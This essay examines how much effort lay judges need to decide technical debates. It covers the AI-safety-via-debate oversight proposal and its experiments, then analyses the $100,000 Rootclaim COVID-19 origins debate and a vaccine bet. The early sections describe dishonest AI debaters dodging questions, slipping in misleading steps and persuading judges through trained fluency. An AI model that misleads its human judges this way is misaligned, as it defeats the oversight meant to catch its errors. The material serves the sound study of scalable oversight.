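# How much effort lay judges need in long technical debates

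## What does a lay judge of a technical debate have to do?

A lay judge decides between experts on a question outside the judge's own expertise. Jurors do this when two engineers or two physicians testify against each other, and ministers, arbitrators and members of citizen panels do it too. The judges of the $100,000 debate on the origins of COVID-19 were in much the same position. The experts' debate should bring out enough of what they know for an outsider to choose well. Courts and committees have long faced the practical question of how much time the outsider must spend for this to work. Since 2018, the question has also applied to the supervision of artificial intelligence.

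### The proposal to have AI systems debate

Developers train AI systems partly by having people rate their outputs and pushing the systems towards whatever is rated highly. This works only as far as the raters can tell good work from bad. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, warn that people may struggle to efficiently judge the actions of systems that match or exceed human abilities. Scalable oversight is the name for methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not evaluate unaided. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the idea these methods share as reducing harder problems to easier ones, on which human judgment is reliable.

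Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two AI systems see the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards winning. Judges are needed only during training. Afterwards, a user can ask a question and take the opening answer without a debate.

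"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday, where one system, Alice, proposes Alaska and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bali wins. The judge started out knowing nothing about passport offices and never had to compare beaches or flight times. The debate follows one line of objections and replies through a huge tree of possible ones. If both sides are strong, that line is evidence about the rest of the tree, because Alice would have raised a better objection if she had one.

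Lay judging of technical debates depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. It reflects the hope that judging an argument takes less knowledge than producing one. This is true in the board game Go. A beginner cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can watch two copies of the program play to the end and count the score.

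Another example comes from arithmetic. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. She splits that half again, and after about thirty splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. The judge has only had to do some addition and check whether one number is prime, while counting the primes directly might have meant going through all billion numbers. This method generalises widely in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can run only fairly quick procedures could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy,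 since people are not algorithms. Later formal work, such as *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), measures how little such a judge needs to look at.

The only experiment with results in the 2018 paper used an image classifier as the judge, not a person. Two programs that could see a handwritten digit took turns revealing six of its pixels to the classifier. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to name in advance. The classifier favored the true digit 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% accuracy when it saw six random pixels. This shows that opponents can be good at selecting evidence for a limited judge, but not how much effort a human judge would need.

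To test whether the second debater is worth having, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, a simpler setup that Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. One adviser argues for one of two answers, which has an even chance of being wrong, and the judge exchanges messages with the adviser before deciding. They meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary human feedback, in which a single knowledgeable system addresses a person who cannot tell whether it is right. The comparison may be too harsh on consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) prefers an "open" consultancy because the standard version penalises the lone adviser by forcing it to argue for falsehoods.

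Such comparisons also need ground truth, a known correct answer against which the experimenter can score the verdict. Irving and Askell (2019) acknowledge in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that this is awkward, because debate is meant to settle questions that have no other source of truth, yet experimenters can only tell whether judges are right on questions with known answers. The judge also needs some independent basis for a verdict, and would have none in a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw.

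Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran one of the larger recent tests of debate, with 507 human participants across five experiments. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and the experiments were designed so that about half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge read about 600 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve with consultancy. The debate took only a few minutes to read, but it left judges not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

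### Five kinds of work

In a hypothetical case, an inspector finds a 32-millimetre crack in a steel girder of a road bridge. One engineer wants the county to close the bridge today, while another thinks it can stay open until the repairs planned for the autumn. A county councillor who trained as a historian has to decide.

The councillor first has to hear the debate, which means reading two reports and listening to the engineers for three hours. One engineer describes a fatigue crack approaching its critical length, and the other disputes the fracture toughness of the steel. The councillor doesn't know these terms and spends an afternoon studying the background. The councillor learns that each passing lorry lengthens a crack slightly, and that beyond a certain length (shorter in brittle steel than in tough steel) the girder can snap without warning. This is domain learning. The councillor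 only wants to follow the argument, and will leave the calculation of the critical length to the engineers.

The judge then has to ask questions, such as how anyone knows that the crack is growing. The engineer who wants the bridge closed answers that an inspection three years ago recorded 20 millimetres. The other replies that the earlier inspector measured through paint, which hid the ends of the crack, so it may have been 32 millimetres long even then. For the moment, the engineers are arguing about paint rather than metallurgy. If the judge doesn't ask questions, the experts may not notice confusion that they are best placed to clear up. In a trial debate on theoretical computer science, Irving and Askell found that even the layperson who was present picked the lying expert, having misunderstood the question without the honest expert realising it.

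The councillor can look into the paint by checking the old inspection report in the county archive, which records whether the inspector stripped the girder before measuring. This takes half an hour and no engineering knowledge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates two ways a check like this can go wrong. The check itself may pass a false claim, as when the old report is mistaken, or the person may carry it out badly, as when the councillor reads the entry for the wrong girder.

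The judge's last task is to write the verdict. The councillor drafts a paragraph ordering the bridge closed because the crack is growing, and notices halfway through that nobody has said how far it would grow by autumn. The councillor then spends another hour asking questions. Giving a verdict with reasons takes much more effort than just choosing a side, partly because writing the reasons exposes gaps like this one.

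Judge effort is the sum of all five, and experiments on AI debate usually leave some of them out. Michael and colleagues based their debates on fictional stories, so prior study could not help the judge, and their software marked the debaters' quotations as verbatim, so checking the quotations took almost no effort. Their judges still listened, asked questions and gave the verdict as a probability. In the study by Carro and colleagues, human judges read a finished debate and gave an answer with a confidence score. A "time per debate" figure from either experiment would therefore cover only part of what the councillor did.

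### What the judge pays once and what the judge pays every time

A judge can reuse much of their background study in later debates. The councillor who has learned how steel cracks can use that knowledge in the next bridge dispute, but will have to hear the arguments, ask questions, run checks and reach a verdict all over again. If study takes *F* hours and each debate then takes *c* hours, a judge who hears *n* debates in one field spends *F* + *nc* hours in total, or *c* + *F*/*n* hours per debate.

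If the councillor spends five hours studying and seven on everything else, a single dispute takes 12 hours. Over 50 disputes in the same field, the average falls to 7.1 hours, because studying adds only 0.1 hours to each. If the field needs 200 hours of study, a single dispute takes 207 hours, more than a county could reasonably pay for, but 50 disputes take an average of 11. Long preparation therefore suits judges who will return to the same field, which most jurors don't.

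The line between one-time study and per-debate work is not quite sharp. Knowing about steel helps little in a dispute over corroded concrete, so the judge has to do some new study whenever the subject changes. Some per-debate work also gets easier with practice, for example once the judge knows where the county keeps its inspection reports. In AI training, the effort can also be spread over more debates. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates, so that people would hear only a fraction of them.

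### The novice and the two experts

The judge cannot work out from this arithmetic how much study is enough, and both too little and too much lead to bad outcomes. A judge who studies too little can rely only on the debaters' manner and credentials. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of human debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019, warns that paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson will produce lazy and incorrect answers. Adding a second physicist to point out the errors does not necessarily solve the problem, because, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) observes, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

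At the other end, a judge who studies for long enough becomes an expert, and could have answered the question without the debate. Michael and colleagues had to guard against a version of this, because in an unlimited debate the debaters could have quoted the entire story to the judge and removed the knowledge gap that the experiment was about. They therefore subtracted a small penalty from the judge's score for each extra round. If a judge gave the correct answer a probability of 80%, another round had to raise it to about 83% to offset the penalty.

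The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), gave the problem its standard form. A novice faces two putative experts who contradict each other. Limits of time, cost or ability keep the novice from becoming an expert before the decision is due. Can the novice, while remaining a novice, be justified in trusting one of them more than the other? Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

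- the arguments that the two experts give;
- the agreement of other experts with one side;
- appraisals of the two by third parties, including their credentials;
- signs of interest or bias;
- their past record of being right.

Everything on the list after the arguments concerns the speakers, and some of it is easy to check. A judge can look up a credential in minutes. Interests are often easy to discover too, and they matter. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The number of experts who agree is less reliable evidence than it looks. A further expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first one is right than when the first one is wrong, and a loyal follower agrees either way. Goldman thinks track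 records may be the best evidence, because a novice can confirm a prediction, such as the date of an eclipse, after the event without understanding how anyone made it. But a juror has no opportunity to collect the witnesses' track records.

When the debaters are two copies of one AI system, as in the experiments of Carro and colleagues and in the 2018 proposal, these aids to judgment largely disappear and the judge has to rely on the arguments. Both copies have the same training, the same record and the same incentive to win. Other models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is hard to weigh.

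Goldman distinguishes two ways a judge can use an expert's arguments. In direct justification, the judge comes to have good reason to accept an argument's premises, sees that they support the conclusion, and believes it on that basis. A novice can't do this for much of an expert's argument, because it consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice can't assess. For the councillor, a statement about the girder's fracture toughness is esoteric, while a statement that the old report mentions stripped paint is exoteric, because anyone who can read can check it.

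In indirect justification, the judge infers from the experts' performance which of them knows more. Suppose one engineer offers a rebuttal to every point the other makes, and the other never rebuts anything. Even a councillor who can't evaluate any of the rebuttals may take this pattern as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first engineer knows more. Goldman is warier of speed and smoothness, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have both without the expertise. This is a greater worry with AI systems that became skilled through training that rewarded them for persuading judges.

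*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, describes two options: assessing the issue oneself or assessing the people who testify. It calls the first extremely unpromising for a novice because the experts have so much more training. The debate proposal in effect relies on this first option, but narrows the issue until a novice can manage it. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice must name the first mistake, and the argument narrows until one inference remains. A judge who doesn't know what a "forgetful functor" is can still see that a conclusion follows from three premises both sides accept. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this, and asked whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

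In early trials with people, Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the correct answer to tricky physics questions more than 90% of the time, within ten minutes. In free-form debates, even very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour did not reliably reach that accuracy, because the dishonest debater could often dodge the question and steer attention away from the weak part of the argument.

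## How much work did the judges of the COVID-19 origins debate do, and was it needed?

The two judges of the COVID-19 origins debate each spent about a hundred hours on it, far more than the one hour that was too little for the judges in OpenAI's physics trials. The two had to decide whether the virus reached people from an infected animal (zoonosis) or escaped from a laboratory. They heard the debate, questioned the debaters, checked claims for themselves and wrote long verdicts.

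The debate began as a bet. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, runs Rootclaim, a project that uses Bayesian reasoning to estimate probabilities for disputed questions. The method starts with the odds between two hypotheses before any evidence is considered. For each piece of evidence, it multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Rootclaim had concluded that a lab leak was the more likely origin of COVID-19, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of its findings against anyone who would debate them. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student with no public reputation in the field, accepted, although the sum was a large part of what he owned.

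The two men used a call on an internet forum to find judges they both accepted. Will van Treuren is a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a doctorate and a background in bacteriology and immunology. Eric Stansifer is an applied mathematician with some experience of mathematical virology. They were lay judges, but their training was close to the subject.

### A hundred hours each

The debate had three sessions. About ten days before each one, the debaters shared their slides. The judges sent written questions, and two days before the session the debaters replied in writing to the judges and to each other. At the session, both sides gave opening arguments and then spent about three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. The first session covered epidemiology, mainly the early cases in Wuhan. The second covered the genetics of the virus, with the biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin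 taking Wilf's place. In the third, Wilf and Miller argued over how to turn the evidence into odds and gave their closing arguments.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who held the stakes in escrow, gives the debate's total length as 15 hours, while a viewer's account, *Rootclaim covid origins debate*, gives "17+ hours". The planned format is compatible with both, since the three sessions would total 18 hours if each side opened for an hour and a half, and 13.5 if the two openings together took that long. The recordings seem to run to about 17 hours, and Alexander's figure is probably rounded or leaves out the breaks. The difference matters little here, because listening was the smaller part of the judges' work.

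Alexander estimates that each judge spent about 100 hours on the debate. They spent about 15 hours watching and moderating it, and the other 85 doing research to double-check the participants' claims and writing the verdict. The contestants paid each judge $5,000, or about $50 an hour.

Only Alexander reports the 100 hours, and one round number is unlikely to be right for both judges. Van Treuren's verdict ran to about 10,000 words and Stansifer's to about 30,000. At 500 words an hour, which is fast for careful argument, writing would have taken van Treuren 20 of his 85 hours and Stansifer 60. Either Stansifer did much less checking than van Treuren or, more plausibly, he worked well over 100 hours. The figure also excludes the time the judges had spent learning relevant background years earlier. Someone who first had to learn what a viral lineage is would need more time.

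### What the judges made of their own numbers

Each judge gave a separate verdict and could have declared a draw, but both chose Miller. Both also calculated odds, though neither relied heavily on them.

Stansifer explained at length which considerations had influenced him, then added a calculation. He doubted that it was "even an appropriate way" to compare the hypotheses, but including one seemed fair after he had criticised Rootclaim's at such length. Van Treuren reached an answer by intuitive reasoning, ran a Bayesian analysis separately, and was relieved when the two agreed. He wrote that he was not skilled in the method and had surely made significant mistakes, which more time and practice would reduce. He thought such calculations maximise "legibility, not objectivity", because choosing what to count and what value to give it still depends on intuition, which readers have more trouble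 seeing there.

The calculations are still useful because they show where the two judges differed after all that work. The table compares some of their estimates with the debaters'. Miller had to rearrange a few of Stansifer's figures to fit a common layout, but none of the individual estimates below were among them.

| Estimate | Wilf | Van Treuren | Stansifer | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years between serious natural coronavirus pandemics | 20 | 66 | 160 | 20 |
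| Chance that the Wuhan laboratory secretly or privately held a suitable starting virus | 50% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Weight of the first known cases being at the market | 2 to 1 for animals | 1,000 to 1 for animals | 2,000 to 1 for animals | 4,000 to 1 for animals |
| Weight of an unusual 12-letter insertion in the virus's genome | 20 to 1 for the lab | 25 to 1 for the lab | 20 to 1 for the lab | 5 to 1 for the lab |
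| Final odds, with all other evidence | about 530 to 1 for the lab | about 285 to 1 for animals | about 1,300 to 1 for animals | about 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for animals |

The judges' final odds were within a factor of five of each other, but their intermediate estimates differed much more. Van Treuren gave a 1% chance that the Wuhan Institute of Virology held an unpublished virus close enough to turn into the COVID-19 virus, while Stansifer put it at 50%. According to Miller, Stansifer later said that he thought the true figure was lower and that he hadn't needed to estimate it to reach his answer. He also thought his starting odds favored a lab leak far too much, but used them anyway.

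A judge can save a great deal of work by leaving a point unstudied if granting it to the losing side would not change the verdict. The final odds then no longer reflect what the judge believes, which is one more reason not to take the 1,300 to 1 literally.

Neither judge could treat the early cases at the market this way. Both calculations depended on how much those cases proved. Without them, van Treuren's total becomes about 3.5 to 1 for a lab leak and Stansifer's about 1.5 to 1, although Stansifer's total already includes his concessions to the lab-leak side.

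### One disputed point: the early cases at the market

The Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan sold live wild animals, including raccoon dogs, which can catch and transmit the virus. The first officially confirmed patient, on 11 December 2019, was a vendor there. The next four patients also came from the market, as did about half of the 40 after them. Miller argued that about one in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked at the market, so a virus from a laboratory had about a one in 10,000 chance of appearing there first. Wilf argued that this cluster of cases was almost worthless as evidence. To choose between them, a judge had to learn about several different fields.

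Some of the debate concerned medical testing. If people elsewhere in Wuhan had caught the virus earlier, the market was only the place where doctors noticed it. Wilf pointed to 92 suspected earlier cases. Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* traces that number to investigators working with the World Health Organization (WHO). They collected 76,253 hospital records of fever, flu and similar illness from the two months before the outbreak and picked out 92 compatible with COVID-19. After a closer review, they rejected all 92. They also tested blood from the 67 patients they could trace and found no antibodies to the virus.

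A sceptic observed that 67 negative antibody tests out of 67 looked too clean. About 4.4% of Wuhan's people had caught the virus by the end of the first wave, so 67 people picked at random would all test negative only about 5% of the time. But antibodies fade, and the investigators drew the blood more than a year after the illnesses. A judge who doesn't know this might mistake an ordinary result for a sign of fraud. The fading also means a judge has to give the negative tests less weight, as the investigators did when they wrote that they could not exclude earlier transmission. Researchers also tested about 30,000 blood donations from that autumn and found no trace of the virus. Alexander considers this better evidence, assuming that antibodies keep in stored blood.

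Miller also replied that hospitals would have noticed four extra weeks of spread. Infections doubled about every 3.5 days early in the pandemic, so four more weeks would have meant eight more doublings, or 256 times as many infections. Any judge can check that arithmetic in a minute. Wilf answered that the virus might have spread more slowly before anyone discovered it, and a judge needs some epidemiology to assess that.

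Other parts required no science. Early records listed a Mr Chen, who had no connection with the market, as falling ill on 8 December, before the vendor. Miller said that Chen had gone to hospital that day with a dental problem and developed COVID-19 on the 16th. Wilf objected that this rested on a single anonymous interview. Alexander looked into it and found that the later date was attributed to two hospital doctors and had been cross-checked against a Chinese data repository and a table in a published paper. The argument continued, because somebody must have infected Chen, and nobody had found a link between that person and the market. Connor Reed, a British man in Wuhan, told reporters that he had caught the virus in November. He said in one interview that he was home from hospital within about a day, and in another that he had stayed for two weeks. Alexander concluded that the story was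 invented, while Rootclaim regards Reed as an ordinary witness who described his symptoms accurately.

The judge also had to understand sampling bias. If doctors look for a disease mainly among people who have been to a market, the market will seem to be its source. Whether this happened depends on the dates. Doctors noticed the connection to the market on 30 December, and it became part of the diagnostic criteria on 3 January. A study led by the biologist Michael Worobey therefore counted only patients who fell ill in December, and looked separately at those diagnosed before the criteria changed. In one group of Wuhan hospitals, 10 of the 19 earliest patients had links to the market. A study on 2 January found links for 27 of 41 patients.

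Alexander refers doubters to five pages of the supplement to Worobey's paper. Reading them takes perhaps half an hour, but a judge first has to know which pages to read, and much of the help a well-prepared debater gives is in finding them.

The physicist Michael Weissman raised an objection that takes longer to assess. If the outbreak began at the market, patients with no known connection to it caught the virus through longer chains of infection, so they should live further away than patients with a connection, but the map shows them living closer. Weissman infers that doctors found the unconnected patients by searching near the market. Alexander replies that vendors could have infected people at nearby restaurants, who would then live close by and have no known connection, while shoppers who crossed the city for unusual meat took the virus home. Both explanations are plausible, and a judge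 would have to build a model of the outbreak to work out which is more likely.

A judge who accepted all of Miller's facts would still have to decide how likely a virus from a laboratory was to show up first at this market. Wilf described a crowded building with 10,000 visitors a day, poor ventilation and cold, wet surfaces on which the virus survives. He added that when China had otherwise stamped out the virus, several new outbreaks also began at seafood markets, and nobody suspects that an infected animal started those. Miller answered that the virus had spread through the Huanan market no faster than elsewhere, and that imported frozen food had started the later outbreaks. Alexander cites Chinese research on the largest of these, at Beijing's Xinfadi market, which traced the first infections to a stall selling imported salmon. The researchers tested 3,582 fish from the supplier's sealed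 packages and found the virus on five. Alexander grants that Chinese officials were biased towards frozen-food explanations.

A judge could look up nearly every fact in this dispute, but had to use judgment to weigh the market evidence, on which both calculations depended. Wilf put its weight at 2 to 1, while the judges, who had heard the same arguments, put it at 1,000 to 1 and 2,000 to 1.

### Would fewer hours have given the same verdict?

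Alexander watched all 15 hours of the debate. He moved from about 50-50 to 90-10 in favor of an animal origin, and thought he had learned more than he would have from 15 hours of research on his own. In *Rootclaim covid origins debate*, the viewer reports starting at 65–80% for a lab leak and ending below 10%. Another viewer, who saw only the opening arguments and some later parts and read a written summary, went from about 70% for a lab leak to between 1% and 5%. On this evidence, a person could reach the same conclusion as the judges with 15% of their effort or less.

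These viewers chose to watch, and people are more likely to write about a debate if it changed their minds. Not everyone who followed this one changed their mind. One of Alexander's readers still favored the lab leak, put off by how often Miller explained away a witness as a liar. Another, who admitted that he couldn't follow the science, moved away from the lab leak by judging whose evidence held up under attack. Judging this way, which Goldman calls indirect justification, takes very little study.

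A prediction market on the outcome of the debate opened at 70-30 for the lab-leak side and moved towards Miller as the videos came out. But its traders were predicting the two judges' decisions, and Alexander suspects that some late trades reflected hints in the participants' behaviour. A separate market on the origin of the virus moved only from about 70% to 60% for a lab leak. Many of its traders probably either had not watched the debate or thought that Miller had debated better but was not right.

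A group of superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction, studied the origins question in depth at around the same time and put the probability of an animal origin at 75%. They reached the same conclusion as the judges but were far less sure of it. They were not independent of the debate, which they listed among the ten sources they found especially interesting. In a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists, respondents also leaned towards an animal origin.

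More work did not bring anyone much closer on the odds. Alexander exchanged about 100 emails with Wilf and Miller over several weeks. Under pressure from Wilf, he cut his factor for the market from 10,000 to 500. He divided by four because the market was only one of the places in Wuhan where a virus could have passed from animals to people, and by another five for the chance that his whole approach was wrong. After the emails and a long series of replies to readers' objections, he was still at 90-10. His first full calculation, which contained errors, had given 99.999%, but he had been planning to ignore that result.

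Daniel Filan, another spectator who made a full calculation, put the odds of an animal origin at about 25 to 1, and Alexander put them at about 17 to 1. Alexander describes the spread among the four neutral analysts as 50-fold, but the gap between his own odds and Stansifer's is closer to 80-fold. The spread did no harm here because all four favoured an animal origin. In a closer case it would have decided the outcome, since a 16-fold change in the odds is enough to move from an 80% probability for one answer to an 80% probability for the other.

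So the extra 85 hours were not needed to pick this winner, though they may have been needed to trust the choice. All the spectators watched the same performance, and Miller performed very well. Alexander describes him as having a ready-made set of slides for almost any challenge, and Wilf conceded in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone in the world. If Miller had been fluent but wrong, someone who only watched would have had little chance of noticing. A judge who checks claims outside the debate could catch a false one, and both judges still sided with Miller after checking.

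Alexander found about one mistake by Miller in 15 hours of debate. Miller had confused two kinds of laboratory mouse when he said that growing the virus in one of them would leave a telltale mutation. He admitted the error as soon as he noticed it. It could not have affected the judges' odds, because neither judge gave any weight to the argument it was part of.

Agreement between two judges is still weak evidence that they are right. Before the debate, Miller estimated that a fair-minded judge had an 80% chance of favouring him, so two independent judges would both decide against him only 4% of the time. But van Treuren and Stansifer read the same slides and heard the same two advocates, so an argument that misled one could easily mislead the other. Nobody can check whether their verdicts were right either, because the question has no known answer.

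In those hours, the judges also wrote 40,000 words explaining their verdicts. This let outsiders see which estimates they relied on and gave the loser specific points to dispute.

### Wilf's case against the verdict

Wilf did not accept the result. He respected the judges' effort but thought they had made mistakes in probability. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had raised its estimate of the probability of a lab leak.

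Wilf (2024) complains in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* that judges who could not decide between the two sides ended up with "some average of the two", which favoured whoever had given the more extreme numbers. He believes that an estimate of 1 in 10,000 is almost never justified outside well-understood fields, because the chance of an error in the reasoning is larger than that. For example, a laboratory may report a one-in-a-billion DNA match, but a mix-up of samples is far more likely. Wilf therefore kept his own numbers moderate, while Miller did not. He said he could have argued that the insertion in the virus's genome was a one-in-a-million accident of nature, but had claimed only about 1 in 20.

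A debater can gain by making bolder claims even when the judge discounts both sides. Suppose one debater claims a factor of 10,000 and the other, with equally good evidence, claims 20. If the judge discounts each claim to its square root, the factors become 100 and about 4.5, which leaves the bolder debater ahead by a factor of about 22.

But the judges' figures don't look like averages. For the market, the geometric mean of Wilf's 2 and Miller's 4,000 is about 90. The judges chose 1,000 and 2,000, so they had largely accepted Miller's argument. For the insertion, they used roughly Wilf's number. This supports part of Wilf's complaint in a different form, because they accepted his cautious figure and used it alongside a market figure that nobody had reduced as much. The judges denied that their verdicts rested only on the calculations.

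Miller's most extreme total was also partly a reply to an extreme figure from Wilf. Alexander reports that during the debate Wilf mentioned odds of 700 million to one for a lab leak, to illustrate where the evidence would lead without any allowance for human error. Miller answered with a slide that multiplied about twenty factors to reach odds of about 10²⁵ to one against a lab leak. Alexander at first held this against Miller, but later became convinced that the slide was a joke at Rootclaim's expense and apologised.

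Wilf's other main argument is that the market cluster is negligible evidence even if every fact about it is right. He points out that 1 in 10,000 is at best the probability of the cluster given a lab leak, and that a judge must compare it with the probability given an animal origin. He puts the latter below 3%, because in the SARS epidemic of 2003 the virus mostly reached people at restaurants and other food businesses. He also thinks it overconfident to put the probability given a lab leak below 1%. The cluster would then be at most about three times as likely under an animal origin as under a lab leak. Rootclaim calculates in its written response, which Alexander quotes, that this ratio would flip Alexander's own estimates to 94% for a lab leak.

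Alexander replies that scientists had named such markets as a danger in papers from 2004 and 2006, and that the restaurants in question had kept live civets in cages near the diners and later stopped. He also asks why, if the virus had been circulating in Wuhan for weeks, no other shop or café became the centre of a visible cluster. Wilf's method of comparing the two probabilities is correct, and both judges made an allowance of this kind. Van Treuren gave a natural outbreak in Wuhan a 40% chance of starting at the market, and Stansifer gave it 20%. They disagree with Wilf about the 1%, and neither side has data that would compel the other to agree.

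Rootclaim's response argues that to see why the cluster is weak evidence, "one has to commit to learning how to do probabilistic inference correctly", and that Alexander had not found the time. On this view, the judges should have spent their 85 hours studying how to weigh evidence rather than virology and the geography of Wuhan, and more hours on those subjects would not have helped. Wilf said afterwards that he would have spent more of the debate explaining the mathematics if he had realised the judges would attempt it themselves. For future debates, he wants written exchanges instead of video and more frequent checks on what the judges are thinking.

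Nobody has shown that Rootclaim's method gives better answers when other people use it. Wilf's and Miller's totals are more than 23 orders of magnitude apart, and the neutral analysts, who all tried some version of the method, disagreed widely. Alexander proposed a test in which Wilf would train five people until he was satisfied with their skill, and they would then work independently on hard questions to see whether they reached similar odds. In the exchange that Alexander published, Wilf replied that this would not persuade a wide audience, but that he had no better idea. Until someone runs such a test, a judge has no good reason to spend hours on the method instead of the evidence.

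Some critics want the judges' work to go on indefinitely. Weissman's *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* goes through Alexander's reasoning line by line to show where Weissman thinks the Bayesian argument went wrong. Weissman had also written a 25,000-word analysis favouring a lab leak, but Alexander, after all his other reading, declined to work through its mathematics. Alexander observed that new papers attacking the case for the market appear every few weeks, so a reader who answers one batch soon faces another, without the closing date that a debate judge has.

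### The origins question since the debate

Official bodies have since disagreed about the origin. In January 2025 the CIA assessed a laboratory origin as "more likely", with low confidence, according to the BBC report that Turley (2025) quotes in *L.A. Times Columnist Renews Attacks on the Lab-Leak Theory*. *Controversy over different estimates of covid origins probabilities* (2025) describes a WHO report from later that year that leaned towards an animal origin and called the work "unfinished". The same post contrasts that report with analyses by Weissman and the economist Andrew Levin, who both find strong odds for a lab leak. Levin's analysis, also Bayesian, splits the evidence into four factors, according to *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis of the origins of covid?* (2025).

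In August 2026, Turley (2026), in *This is Going to Surprise Some People*, quoted Ashish Jha, who had coordinated the Biden White House's response to COVID-19. Jha took office thinking the outbreak was almost surely natural, but came to consider a lab leak more likely. The same month, Weissman (2026) was revising a paper on the early cases at the market. He argues that the virus had already spread fairly widely before anyone with a known link to the market fell ill.

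## Who is fit to judge, and how are judges found?

Wilf and Miller found their judges by advertising in *Open Thread 283*, one of the weekly notices on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. They offered to pay people to hear or read both cases and come to a conclusion, and asked for applicants who were knowledgeable, unbiased and known for honesty. The debaters then had to agree on each judge. They settled on van Treuren, who has a doctorate from Stanford, and Stansifer, who has one from MIT.

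Both men were lay judges only in comparison with the debaters. A trained immunologist already knows that antibodies fade, and a mathematician who has worked on viruses already knows what a doubling time implies. Both points were central to the argument about the market, so the debate is little guide to how a typical juror would have coped with the same material. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the judges most of the credit for how well the debate went, and adds that the stakes had to be high enough for neither side to begrudge $5,000 per judge. The two fees came to 5% of the $200,000 that the debaters put up. Rootclaim will also accept bets as small as $10,000 a side, where the same fees would be half the total stake.

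In the default rules it offers challengers, Rootclaim asks for two judges with strong analytical skills, relevant experience, no relevant bias and no previous endorsement of either side. For a dispute over the 2013 chemical attack in Ghouta, Syria, it suggests someone who can understand organic chemistry, ballistics, geolocation and video forensics. Hardly anyone has training in all four, so even a carefully chosen judge would be a layperson for much of that debate.

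When each side can veto candidates, it will reject those with an obvious bias, such as a published opinion, but biases that neither side notices will remain. The COVID-19 advertisement reached the readers of a single blog that regularly discusses Bayesian reasoning, so the applicants were probably more willing than most scientists to take Wilf's method seriously. Wilf lost anyway, but a similar bias among applicants could decide a closer debate.

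Vetoes cause little trouble when both sides expect a fair judge to agree with them. Miller and Wilf were each confident that they could persuade a fair judge, so both could accept the same person. Agreeing on a judge is much harder when one side believes a whole profession is unfair.

### The vaccine debate that waited for judges

Steve Kirsch, a wealthy campaigner against vaccines, offered to bet $500,000 on a debate about whether the COVID-19 vaccines work. The medical evidence is heavily against him, and Wilf took the bet. In March 2024, Alexander reported that the two had spent a year unable to agree on judges. *Saar Wilf*, an index of passages from his blog, records that Alexander had written after an earlier impasse that Kirsch had backed out, and then corrected this.

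Kirsch (2023) writes in *My $10K bet with Avi Bitterman the whole story* that he and Bitterman never agreed on who would judge their bet or how to determine a winner, and that Bitterman claimed victory anyway. In September 2025, Kirsch and a partner debated two opponents in New York on six questions about vaccines and COVID-19, again without a neutral referee or an agreed test for winning. Kirsch conceded in *The "Greatest debate in vaccine history?* that the event resolved nothing.

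The debate with Wilf eventually took place. In November 2025, more than two and a half years after Wilf took the bet, American Affidavit's *The $3.3M debate* (2025) reposted a newsletter in which Kirsch was preparing his closing statement, with $3.3 million now at stake and the judges still to rule. In his public offers in the spring of 2026, Kirsch treats the question as unanswered and mentions no verdict.

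By then the argument had narrowed to Czech records of individual vaccinations and deaths, which Kirsch analysed with his own method. The method produces a ratio, and a value above 1 means that the group with more doses died at a higher rate. Wilf found that Kirsch's program subtracted people with one dose twice when counting the unvaccinated. Correcting this lowered the one-dose ratio from 1.116 to 0.890, which turned an apparent harm into an apparent benefit. The two-dose ratio fell only from 1.278 to 1.200. The newsletter accepts that the bug was real.

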